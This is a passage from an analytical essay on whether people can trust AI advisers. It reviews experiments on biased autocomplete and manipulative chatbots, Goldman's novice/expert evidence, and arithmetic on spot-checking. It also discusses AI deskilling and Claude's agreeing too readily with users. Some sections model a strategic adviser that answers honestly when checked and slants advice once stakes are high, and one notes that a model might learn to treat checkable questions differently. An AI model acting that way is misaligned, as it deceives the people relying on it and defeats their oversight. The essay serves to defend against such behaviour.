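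Many of the same researchers then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), reported that people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position and that a majority were unaware its suggestions were biased. Particle News, a news aggregator, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 in its summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

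Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that telling people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent its suggestions from shifting their opinions. The suggestions changed opinions more than giving people ready-made arguments did, and they worked on participants of all political leanings.

One explanation for why a half-finished sentence is more persuasive than a whole argument is that people come to believe what they have written themselves. But this can't be the full explanation, because Particle News reports that attitudes also moved among people who did not accept the suggested text. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, offers another possibility. People who write alone search their memory for ideas, whereas people with an assistant spend more of their effort evaluating and developing the ideas it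 suggests. Someone who rejects a suggestion has still spent time thinking about the assistant's point instead of their own.

This would also help explain why a warning has so little effect. It may make a writer more critical of the AI's suggestions, but it doesn't give her the ideas she would have had without them.

### Steering without obvious tricks

People who try to spot manipulation may look for guilt trips, scare stories or false urgency. An experiment from Google DeepMind suggests that this would miss most of it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Each person considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. (The funds and supplements were invented.)

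All participants received one-sided information. A third of them read it on cards, and the others discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one version, the model was instructed to pursue the goal with manipulative techniques. In the other, it was given the goal but no such techniques, and was instructed not to make things up or deceive anyone.

On public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or attempts to make people doubt their own perception, compared with 8.8% of the second version's replies. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how they affected people's beliefs or their willingness to act on them, and both had more influence than the cards. Someone watching for these techniques would have found none in about nine out of ten of the second version's replies.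 Appeals to fear and guilt, perhaps the easiest techniques to recognise, were associated with less change in belief.

The model had its largest effects on investment decisions, where it also got more people to stake part of a bonus payment on their chosen strategy. Its effects were smallest on health. On that topic, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing leanings, though the manipulative version was better than the cards at reversing them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been unusually convincing, and that safety training may have made the model less engaging on medical topics.

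The people who read cards also received one-sided information, so these comparisons measure what a conversation adds to a slanted text, not the full effect of the slant. The study was about influence rather than detection, and no group received a warning. Participants learned of the deception only after the last measurement, so the study can't show whether learning of it changed their minds.

### Would the minister do any better?

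In all of these experiments, researchers made the AI take a side. The results show how little people resist slanted advice, but they can't show how often an ordinary adviser slants its advice without instructions. It is unclear whether an unintended slant would be easier or harder to notice than a deliberate one. A model with no instruction to persuade would probably slant its advice less strongly, which would give people less to notice.

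The stakes were also low. A person choosing a free e-book has little reason to question the chatbot's motives. The minister is spending her ministry's money, so she has more reason to be careful. But an interested party would also have more reason to steer her, and could do so more effectively than the study, which promoted books at random. Salvi and colleagues point out that a real advertiser would match its products to each customer.

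The experiments were also short. The book experiment took about 11 minutes, and participants in the political one exchanged an average of five messages with the chatbot. With longer use, people might learn to recognise an adviser's habits, or they might come to trust it and stop looking. Covert influence may last longer outside the laboratory. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for four months. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, often claiming personal experiences or professional expertise. The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers after it had ended. But the accounts posed as human opponents in a debate rather than advisers, and nobody measured how many readers had guessed they were AI.

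The participants mostly had no way to check what the AI told them. Salvi and colleagues asked readers not to look up the books online, and Akbulut and colleagues did not let people leave the browser window. These restrictions make sense in an experiment, but they limit the results to whether people sense steering while reading, not whether they could uncover it by investigating. The minister's staff can look up trials, and she can ask the adviser to make the opposite case. The experiments give her a reason to make both checks routine, since she can't count on becoming suspicious when the adviser steers her.

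There is little evidence that knowing about AI helps people notice or resist steering. Only Fisher and colleagues report a test of this, and they relied on people's own ratings of how much they knew. Democrats who said they knew more than most were less affected on the conservative topics, but the budget task produced only two marginal results, one for each party. People who call themselves knowledgeable may also differ in other ways, such as education or stubbornness. Fisher and colleagues suggest that teaching people about AI could protect them, but they describe the finding as a hypothesis for further study. Akbulut and colleagues surveyed participants' AI literacy, but their main results do not compare people by it. Salvi and colleagues leave the question to future work. About three-quarters of their participants used AI assistants at least a few times a week, so familiarity alone was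 evidently not enough to make most of them suspicious.

None of these experiments tested the effect of expertise in the subject of the advice. Some of the frequent readers may well have known some of the books on offer, but the main results do not show whether that made them harder to steer. Fisher and colleagues deliberately chose obscure topics, and the DeepMind study used fictional funds and supplements. An epidemiologist reading the minister's briefing might notice that it leaves out a well-known trial, but she would find it harder to notice the slant in a briefing that mentions every trial and describes some less enthusiastically.

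## What does a good track record prove?

If the minister cannot judge a briefing by reading it, she can look at how the adviser's earlier briefings turned out. People choose doctors and mechanics this way without knowing much about medicine or engines. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discussed this as part of the novice/expert problem: how can someone who knows little about a field, and has no time to learn it, decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe? He listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use:

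- the experts' arguments, including how they answer each other
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who assess experts, including credentials such as degrees
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Goldman had human experts in mind. Much of this evidence is weaker when the expert is an AI system.

### Goldman's evidence, applied to an AI adviser

A novice rarely learns much from an expert's arguments directly, because she can't judge the premises or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman thought she could still learn from watching two experts debate. If one rebuts every point and the other can't, the first probably knows more. He was warier of quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much. A language model replies quickly and smoothly to nearly everything, so the minister should give its fluency no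 weight.

Agreement can be worthless too. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let H be the claim that screening is the best programme, X the fact that one adviser endorses H, and Y the fact that another does. How far the two endorsements together should move the minister depends on

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

If the second adviser always copies the first, the right-hand fraction is 1/1, and the second endorsement adds nothing. The same is true if it copies only 80% of the time, as long as it is equally likely to copy a wrong answer and a right one. If the minister puts her question to two products built on the same model, the second answer is close to a copy. (Advisers built on different models may be more independent.)

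Goldman argued that credentials ultimately rest on agreement with whoever awards them. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a result from an outside test, which is only as reliable as the test itself.

Interests are easier to find out. The minister can look up who built her adviser and how they make money. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Goldhaber, in *The Levels of Trust*, notes that a company whose AI carries advertising has a reason to flatter its sponsors, and that governments would have a reason to pressure a system that many voters consult. But a model can also pick up a slant that serves nobody, such as a tendency to quote relative risks. Goldman warns that outsiders have trouble seeing a bias that a whole field shares.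 If every developer trains its models to please the people who rate their answers, comparing the developers' interests won't reveal the slant their models share.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. But a novice who can't judge an adviser's answers this year couldn't have judged last year's either. Goldman answers that some claims become easier to judge with time. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. If someone makes many such claims and they keep coming true, a novice can conclude that this person knows something the novice doesn't. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of thousands and the patient recovers.

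This evidence is easier to collect for an AI adviser than for a person. Goldman's example of a novice who lacks it is a juror, who can't leave the courtroom to find out how often an expert witness has been right. The minister's staff could put several hundred test questions to an AI system in an evening, but the resulting record applies only to the model they tested. Once the developer replaces that model, the ministry has to rely on something like Goldman's weaker inference, from a proven expert to the people that expert has trained.

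People may also read too much into the mistakes they happen to see. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some versions overlooked an invalid choice at first. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule, but people who had seen the mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return. When an AI assistant visibly corrected the mistake, trust in the assistant didn't rise correspondingly. If people react to an AI adviser's mistakes as they did to the human adviser's, a developer who wants their trust gains most by removing the mistakes they can see, which are the ones they can check.

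### Admitting ignorance

Mattias Skipper, in *The Humility Heuristic*, proposes another sign for novices to look for: people worth trusting admit what they don't know. Let Tp mean that the adviser asserts p, and Hq that the adviser admits to not knowing whether some claim q is true. Skipper argues that in most ordinary situations

P(p | Tp and Hq) > P(p | Tp).

He proves that this inequality holds under three conditions:

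- If p is false, the adviser is less likely to assert it given the admission.
- The admission does not make p less likely.
- The admission does not make the adviser less likely to assert p.

The argument depends mainly on the first condition. The other two hold whenever the admission is irrelevant both to p and to what the adviser will say about p.

Suppose half of all advisers are careful and right 90% of the time, while the rest guess and are right half the time. The minister thinks the vaccination drive has a 50% chance of reaching its target, and her adviser says it will. She should now raise her estimate to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. The adviser also admits that it doesn't know how many nurses will retire next year. If careful advisers make such admissions 60% of the time and guessers 20% of the time, the probability that her adviser is careful rises from 50% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) =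 75%. Her estimate that the drive will reach its target should then rise to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80%.

The extra ten points come from the gap between 60% and 20%. If developers trained every model to say "I don't know" equally often, the minister would learn nothing from hearing it. Skipper considers a corrupt politician who wants to help the oil industry and expresses humility about free education so that the public will trust him about fossil fuels. He accepts that people can exploit the heuristic this way, but thinks its benefits outweigh the risk.

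That is plausible for the mix of people we meet in ordinary life, since few of them plan their humility, but less so for a single AI model that advises thousands of organisations, because one trained habit of modesty would mislead all of them. The heuristic is also better at exposing bluffing than slant, because an adviser that leans towards screening can be sincerely humble about everything else.

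### Where only the competent can recognise competence

A novice can use a track record only if she can recognise success. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field obvious if outsiders can recognise success in it, as they can in car repair, and subtle if they can't. Number theory is subtle, and a good proof looks to him much like mechanically generated garbage. Outsiders can still trust a subtle field if it is linked to an obvious one. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a subtle field without such a link a cognitive island, where people need expertise to recognise expertise. He thinks morality and aesthetics are among the most likely examples.

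The minister's decision depends partly on how to weigh a death at sixty against a healthier start in life, which is a moral question. An adviser's good record of predicting vaccine uptake is no guide to its judgement on that question, because an adviser can predict uptake perfectly whatever value it places on childhood health.

Michael Cholbi, another philosopher, argues that moral experts are no use to anybody, since non-experts can't identify them and experts don't need them. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere between expert and non-expert. A person whose moral judgement is sound but slow can rely on a quicker friend whose conclusions he usually reaches himself later. Someone who knows he has a blind spot about race can turn to a friend whose judgement he has found reliable on other moral questions. A person can even recognise that someone has better moral judgement than he does,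 if she keeps producing arguments that he comes to see as better than his own.

This last sign is dangerous to rely on with an AI adviser. Dai worried about AI systems that produce extremely persuasive but wrong moral arguments, and a person who heard one would also come to see it as better than his own.

People on an island must choose their advisers with whatever judgement they already have. The minister, for example, might give slightly too much weight to benefits that will arrive before the next election. If she tries two advisers, the one that shares this bias will seem more sensible. A year of its briefings will strengthen her bias, and she will then use that more biased judgement to choose the next adviser. Nguyen calls this kind of trap a runaway echo chamber, and it can form without anyone being lazy or dishonest. People are at risk when they rely on experts to check their views,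 use those same views to choose the experts, and have no independent way to discover a failure.

Small errors don't always grow like this. Nguyen's own examples are people who start out badly wrong, such as racists who choose more fanatical racists as advisers. He thinks people whose judgement is mostly sound can use experts to improve it. The minister's error grows because it affects which adviser she picks, and no outside result corrects it. Licensing moral advisers wouldn't solve the problem, because people who disagree about morality would also disagree about who deserves a licence.

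### When it pays an adviser to wait

A track record might also help the minister judge an adviser's motives, but an adviser with opposed interests has a reason to tell the truth until the stakes are high enough to make deception worthwhile. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. That person benefits from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, but can also benefit at some point from exploiting that reputation to deceive.

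Suppose an adviser secretly favours one supplier. It advises a ministry on one contract a month. The tenth contract is worth 100 million, and the others are worth 1 million each. If the adviser slants its advice, the supplier wins that contract, but the ministry finds out and never consults the adviser again. Each month there is also a 10% chance that the ministry drops the adviser for an unrelated reason. Slanting the advice on the first contract gains the supplier 1 million, while waiting for the tenth gains it an expected 0.9⁹ × 100 million, or about 39 million. The adviser is therefore honest for nine months and has a perfect record when it slants its advice on the largest contract.

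The adviser gains by waiting only because the stakes rise. If all the contracts were worth the same, it would slant its advice on the first one, since each month's delay risks losing the chance. It would do the same if the stakes grew steadily by less than about 11% a month. A minister could therefore expose this adviser while little is at stake, by starting with small decisions and raising the stakes slowly. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a game of repeated advice in which one of the two sides controls the stakes. Ministers often don't control them, because they can't choose whether a small epidemic comes before a large one.

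The example also assumes that the ministry discovers the slant. If a slant will never be discovered, it won't damage the adviser's reputation, so the adviser has no reason to wait. Concern for reputation therefore restrains an adviser only on questions whose answers eventually become known.

Goldhaber compares this pattern to a "pig butchering" scam, in which a conman builds trust over time and then uses it to take the victim's money. He imagines an AI, run by a company based in Des Moines, that gives good advice about a trip to Paris and then suddenly tells the user to put all their money into Des Moines merchandise.

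### Why more correct answers may not help

Call an adviser strategic if it answers honestly whenever people can check, and slants some of its other answers. Bayes's rule gives the odds that an adviser is honest rather than strategic after n correct answers to checkable questions:

odds afterwards = odds before × [P(correct | honest) / P(correct | strategic)]ⁿ.

Suppose the minister starts with odds of nine to one that her adviser is honest, and that honest and dishonest advisers both get 98% of checkable questions right. Each correct answer then multiplies her odds by 0.98 / 0.98 = 1, so they are still nine to one after ten thousand correct answers.

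Correct answers help her rule out incompetence, but this can leave her more worried that the adviser is strategic. Suppose she initially sees a 60% chance that the adviser is honest and competent, a 30% chance that it is careless, and a 10% chance that it is strategic and competent. A long run of correct answers nearly rules out carelessness but leaves the odds of honest to strategic at six to one, so the probability that the adviser is strategic rises from 10% to about 14%.

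### The arithmetic of spot checks

The minister can do better if a dishonest adviser sometimes slants answers that her staff can check. Goldhaber describes an AI that gives the true answer 99% of the time and a biased one in the remaining 1%, at important moments. It is easiest to begin with slants that fall at random. The staff pick answers at random and investigate each one so thoroughly that they recognise any slant. The chance that n checks find nothing is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one slant, they need 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, so

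n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 checks.

If checks find no slant in any of the 299 answers, the odds that the adviser is honest, rather than one that slants 1% of its answers, rise about twentyfold, so odds of nine to one would become roughly 180 to one. But an adviser that slants one answer in 200 would still have a 22% chance of passing.

The number of checks needed also depends on how well the checkers recognise slanted advice. If they recognise only one in ten slanted answers, they need 2,995 checks instead of 299. Readers in the book experiment detected the chatbot that concealed its persuasion at about that rate.

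Suppose the ministry asks 10,000 questions a year, and the adviser slants its answers to the 100 most important. A random check of 299 answers will probably still find a slanted one, but it leaves 97% of the answers unexamined, so the ministry may act on many slanted answers before finding one. If the adviser slants only the single most important answer, the check has a 3% chance of including it. The minister can largely fix both problems by having her staff check the most important answers first.

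This doesn't help if her staff can't tell whether those answers are slanted. Suppose they can't judge the answers to 1,000 of the 10,000 questions, and the adviser slants 100 of those. It is still slanting 1% of its answers, but the staff could check the other 9,000 perfectly and find no slant.

To extend the adviser's good record to those 1,000 questions, the minister needs a reason to believe that it treats both kinds of question alike. It may not, even if it isn't acting strategically. Training may reward accuracy on the questions developers can score and persuasiveness on the rest, so a model could learn to behave differently on the two. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge face the same gap between questions people can check and harder ones.

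*Evaluating expertise*, a forum post, distinguishes "black box" assessment, which uses only an expert's past accuracy, from "clear box" assessment, which looks at what makes the expert accurate. Clear box assessment gives a better idea of how far the expertise generalises. For an AI adviser, it would mean examining the model itself, and the minister would need outside help to do that.

### Making the record harder to game

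The minister can make selective honesty riskier by keeping the adviser unsure which answers her staff will check. Let c be the share they check, G the adviser's gain from an unnoticed slant, and L its loss if they catch it. The adviser can expect to gain from slanting an answer if (1 − c)G is greater than cL. If the staff check 3% of answers, L has to be more than 32 times G to deter the adviser, but if they check half, L only has to exceed G. The minister should therefore have them check a large, randomly chosen share of the important answers.

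A lottery can also cover questions that are too expensive to check every time. The ministry can't commission an independent review of every claim about child health, but it could pick one claim in twenty at random and pay for a thorough review.

An AI system might recognise a test question by its wording, so the staff should check answers to real questions, and choose which ones only after the adviser has answered. The threat of a lost reputation also has no effect on a system that ignores future consequences. The checks are still useful in that case, because an adviser that can't tell which answers the staff will examine can't slant only the others. The spot-check arithmetic applies to any slanted answers in the pool the staff draw from.

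Scoring forecasts has a different advantage, which is that nobody knows the right answer when the adviser gives its own. A common method takes the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and an adviser does best on average by reporting the probability it believes. If it believes an event is 70% likely and says so, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it says 90% instead, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

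Small slants barely worsen an adviser's score, though. An adviser that believes a probability is 50% but reports 60% worsens its expected score only from 0.25 to 0.26. No one could detect this slant from a single forecast, yet a single forecast may determine which programme gets the money.

The benefits of the nurse visits will take thirty years to appear, so forecasts about them will be scored too late to help the minister. She can ask for forecasts about earlier signs, such as whether visited children will have fewer hospital stays within two years than similar children elsewhere. This gives her the kind of link that Nguyen looks for between a subtle field and an obvious one. But the link is only as strong as the evidence that early results predict later ones, and if that evidence also comes from the adviser, she still has to trust the adviser.

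Her staff could also ask questions whose answers they know but have never published. If the ministry has unpublished evaluations of old programmes, for example, the staff can give the adviser the files as they stood before those programmes began, ask which programmes it would have funded, and compare its choices with the results. The adviser can't look up the answers, and the questions can be as important as the ones it will face in real use.

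The direction of the adviser's mistakes is also evidence of whether it is neutral. An unbiased adviser should err in favour of screening about as often as against it, so the probability of ten mistakes in a row in favour of screening would be 1 in 1,024.

A ministry will soon run out of such cases, because it can't rely on one again once it has published the results or let the developer train on them. The cases also cover only questions that somebody has already answered. The unpublished files may show whether an old programme kept children out of hospital, but not how to weigh that against a death at sixty.

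## Does relying on AI advice weaken the ability to check it?

Spot checks depend on how well the minister's staff recognise slanted advice, and that ability could decline once the ministry has used the adviser for a few years. People who worry about this often run together four different problems:

- Automation bias: someone accepts the machine's mistake, or misses what the machine missed, when she would have done better alone.
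- Deskilling: staff who used to read trials well lose the ability because the adviser now does the reading.
- Failure to acquire a skill: new staff never learn to read trials at all.
- Loss of the baseline: nobody knows any more how well the ministry would decide without the adviser.

These problems need different remedies. Automation bias can end as soon as someone switches off the AI, but a person who has lost a skill needs retraining, and someone who never had the skill may not realise that anything is missing. A ministry that didn't measure its staff's skills before they started using AI can't tell whether those skills have declined.

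### Experienced doctors

The best evidence on people who already have a skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

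In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, that rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did with the tool off, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors could see that the tool was off, so they weren't just waiting for it to mark the screen. But they had 27.6 years of experience on average and are unlikely to have lost their skill in three months. A lapse of attention seems more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite two experiments on automation bias that are consistent with this. In one, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when an AI tool was helping them. In the other, doctors reading mammograms became worse at detecting cancer when they expected computer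 support.

The Polish comparison can't establish that the tool caused the fall, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to centres with or without it. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones, though adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The fall was largest in the centres that had started with the highest detection rates, which chance would also tend to produce. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so it is unclear whether the doctors missed the growths that matter most.

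A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used an AI tool. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the tool. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. The inexperienced doctors did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' detection rate after using the tool was no better than their rate before it.

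Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. The results could also differ for two other reasons. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show a decline in spotting small ones. The Norwegian trial wasn't randomised either, and its results for experienced doctors don't rule out a modest decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and calls it an early signal, which seems about right.

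The Polish figures are more convincing as an illustration of how a baseline can be lost. With the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That is 2.9 points above the 22.4% rate with the tool off in the same months, but 3.1 points below the 28.4% rate before the tool arrived. The 3.1-point difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A hospital that began keeping records after the tool arrived would record only the 2.9-point gain. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials of these tools have the same flaw, because the doctors in their unaided groups may also have been using AI at other times.

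The same could happen to the minister. After five years, she might compare the adviser's briefings with ones her staff write alone, and find the adviser's clearly better. She would not know how much of the difference came from the adviser's skill and how much from her staff getting worse at writing briefings.

### People who are still learning

Several randomised trials, which can support causal claims, have studied learners. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some pupils at a Turkish high school a chat interface to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Others used GPT Tutor, a version with safeguards that gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had only their textbooks and notes. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in autumn 2023, and the four 90-minute sessions covered about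 15% of the term's curriculum.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, reports that pupils with the plain interface did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. The hints in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm. Since the sessions covered material from that term's course, the lower exam scores mostly reflect pupils failing to learn a new skill rather than losing an old one.

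Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the plain interface as a "crutch". The review agrees that this is plausible but notes that such trials randomise which tool people get, not how they think while using it. The trials therefore show that giving people a tool can reduce what they learn, but don't directly show why.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which programmers learned an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year (InfoQ, 2026). They all took a quiz after two programming tasks. According to The Decoder, the group with AI averaged around 50% and the group without it 65%. The GPT-4o assistant saved about two minutes out of 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

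The quiz tested whether people could read code, find errors in it and understand the ideas behind it, which are the abilities a programmer needs to notice when an AI system has written bad code. Participants who used the assistant to ask conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may have been more capable or curious to begin with.

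Very brief exposure to AI can change how people work alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total. Some participants solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which had the solutions and provided them on request. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and these participants had three more problems to solve alone. A control group worked without AI throughout. All participants could skip problems, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

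| Unaided problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this test by copying answers, so more weak solvers stayed in that group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

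The control group had practised more, and some people in the AI group had apparently become less willing to try, but they hadn't forgotten how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. The reading result is the most worrying for the minister because five practice questions are unlikely to teach an adult much about reading, so the control group's extra practice probably doesn't explain it. Her staff could stop working through trial reports even if they were still able to. However, Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the effect might fade by the next morning. People also have less reason to persist with an online fractions test than with a decision about public money.

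### What happens in ordinary use

Laboratory experiments can't show how often people hand their judgement to an AI in daily life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions go against her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mainly counted conversations that could disempower the user. Examples include Claude confirming a user's delusion, telling her whether her partner is a bad person, and writing messages that she seems to send unchanged.

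Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, though each kind occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always go back and say so.

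About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5% of those on health or on society and culture and less than 1% of those on software. Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing too readily with what the user already thought, and it rarely invented facts. Users typically asked for the verdict or the script themselves and seldom pushed back.

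In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than average for those with moderate or severe potential and for those in which a user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, and those signs often included regret. A developer who relied on ratings to find harmful advice would therefore miss the cases in which the user never realised anything was wrong.

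Training on such ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model, a system that learns which answers people prefer and helps to train assistants. They used prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and found that choosing the answers the model rated highest did not make disempowering ones much more or less common. This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it means the training signal does little to correct the problem.

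Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unclear. A change in what people asked about can't fully explain the rise, because it also happened within high-risk subjects, but the people who leave ratings may have changed. Users who seemed more dependent on Claude were also more likely to show signs of distorted beliefs or actions. Dependence may make people easier to mislead, or people in a crisis may be prone to both.

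Sharma and colleagues didn't measure deskilling, because they looked at single conversations and couldn't see whether anyone's judgement declined over months. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is easier to achieve on a scale with only four levels. The users were also consumers, many of them with personal problems, rather than ministries. Still, the study shows why the minister can't treat her staff's satisfaction with the adviser as evidence that they are using it well.

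### How reliance and detection could feed each other

Suppose the minister's staff have a probability q of catching any given slanted answer. The average number of slanted answers that pass before they catch one is

(1 − q) / q.

With invented figures, if the ministry's staff catch 30% of slanted answers, an average of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, will influence the ministry before staff catch one and have a reason to be suspicious. If their skill declines until they catch only 10%, the average rises to 0.9 / 0.1, or nine, which is nearly four times as many.

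As staff get worse at checking, the adviser also looks better. If one answer in 100 is slanted, staff who catch 30% of slanted answers will find about three in every 1,000 answers, while staff who catch 10% will find about one. The minister would see complaints about the adviser fall by two-thirds and might reasonably conclude that it had improved. She might then cut the time her staff spend on checking, which would lower the catch rate again.

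Suppose staff have a 30% chance of catching the first slanted piece of advice, and each one they miss cuts their chance of catching the next by a fifth, to 24%, then to about 19%, and so on. After five misses, the chance is just under 10%. If it stayed at 30%, staff would eventually catch one, provided the adviser kept producing them. With the decline, there is a 19% chance that they never catch one, however many the adviser produces.

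The loop can also reverse, because discovering a single slant could make the staff suspicious and send them back to reading trials. Rare, modest slants are therefore more dangerous here than frequent or blatant ones, because the staff have fewer chances to notice them before losing their skill.

No experiment has followed the whole loop from using AI, to performing worse without it, to catching fewer of its errors, to relying on it more. The trials with pupils and programmers support the first step, at least for learners. People who perform worse will probably catch fewer errors, and the programming quiz tested error-finding directly. There is less evidence for the last step. Liu and colleagues suggest another way that using AI could increase reliance on it. Someone who gets used to answers in seconds may find working alone slower and harder than before, which gives her another reason to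 ask the AI. She also has fewer chances to find out what she can do by herself. Liu and colleagues offer this as an explanation of their results but did not test it.

### Are calculators any different?

People have used calculators for decades, and few regret being slower at long division. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person who has GPS but can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill but isn't disempowered. The same may be true of someone who relies on AI advice.

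A calculator is safe to rely on because people can check it without the skill it replaces. Anyone can repeat a sum on another machine, or reverse it to see whether the original number comes back. A calculator that got 7 × 8 wrong would give everyone the same wrong answer, and someone would soon notice. A driver misdirected by GPS also finds out, when she arrives at the wrong place.

Even using a calculator requires some skill at arithmetic. Someone multiplying 312 by 48 who types 480 by mistake gets 149,760. She will notice the error only if she can estimate that the answer should be close to 300 × 50, or 15,000. But rough estimating is much easier to keep up than long multiplication.

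The minister's staff can check some of the adviser's work without doing it themselves. For example, they can use a spreadsheet to check the total cost of each programme. But to notice that the adviser has left out an important trial, someone has to know the field or search it again, which is a large part of the work of writing the briefing. If the ministry gives up the skill of finding and judging trials, it can't expect to remain able to check whether the adviser has done this properly.

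Colonoscopy also differs from arithmetic in that an examination where the doctor misses an adenoma looks the same as one where there was nothing to find. The patient may not learn of the mistake for years.

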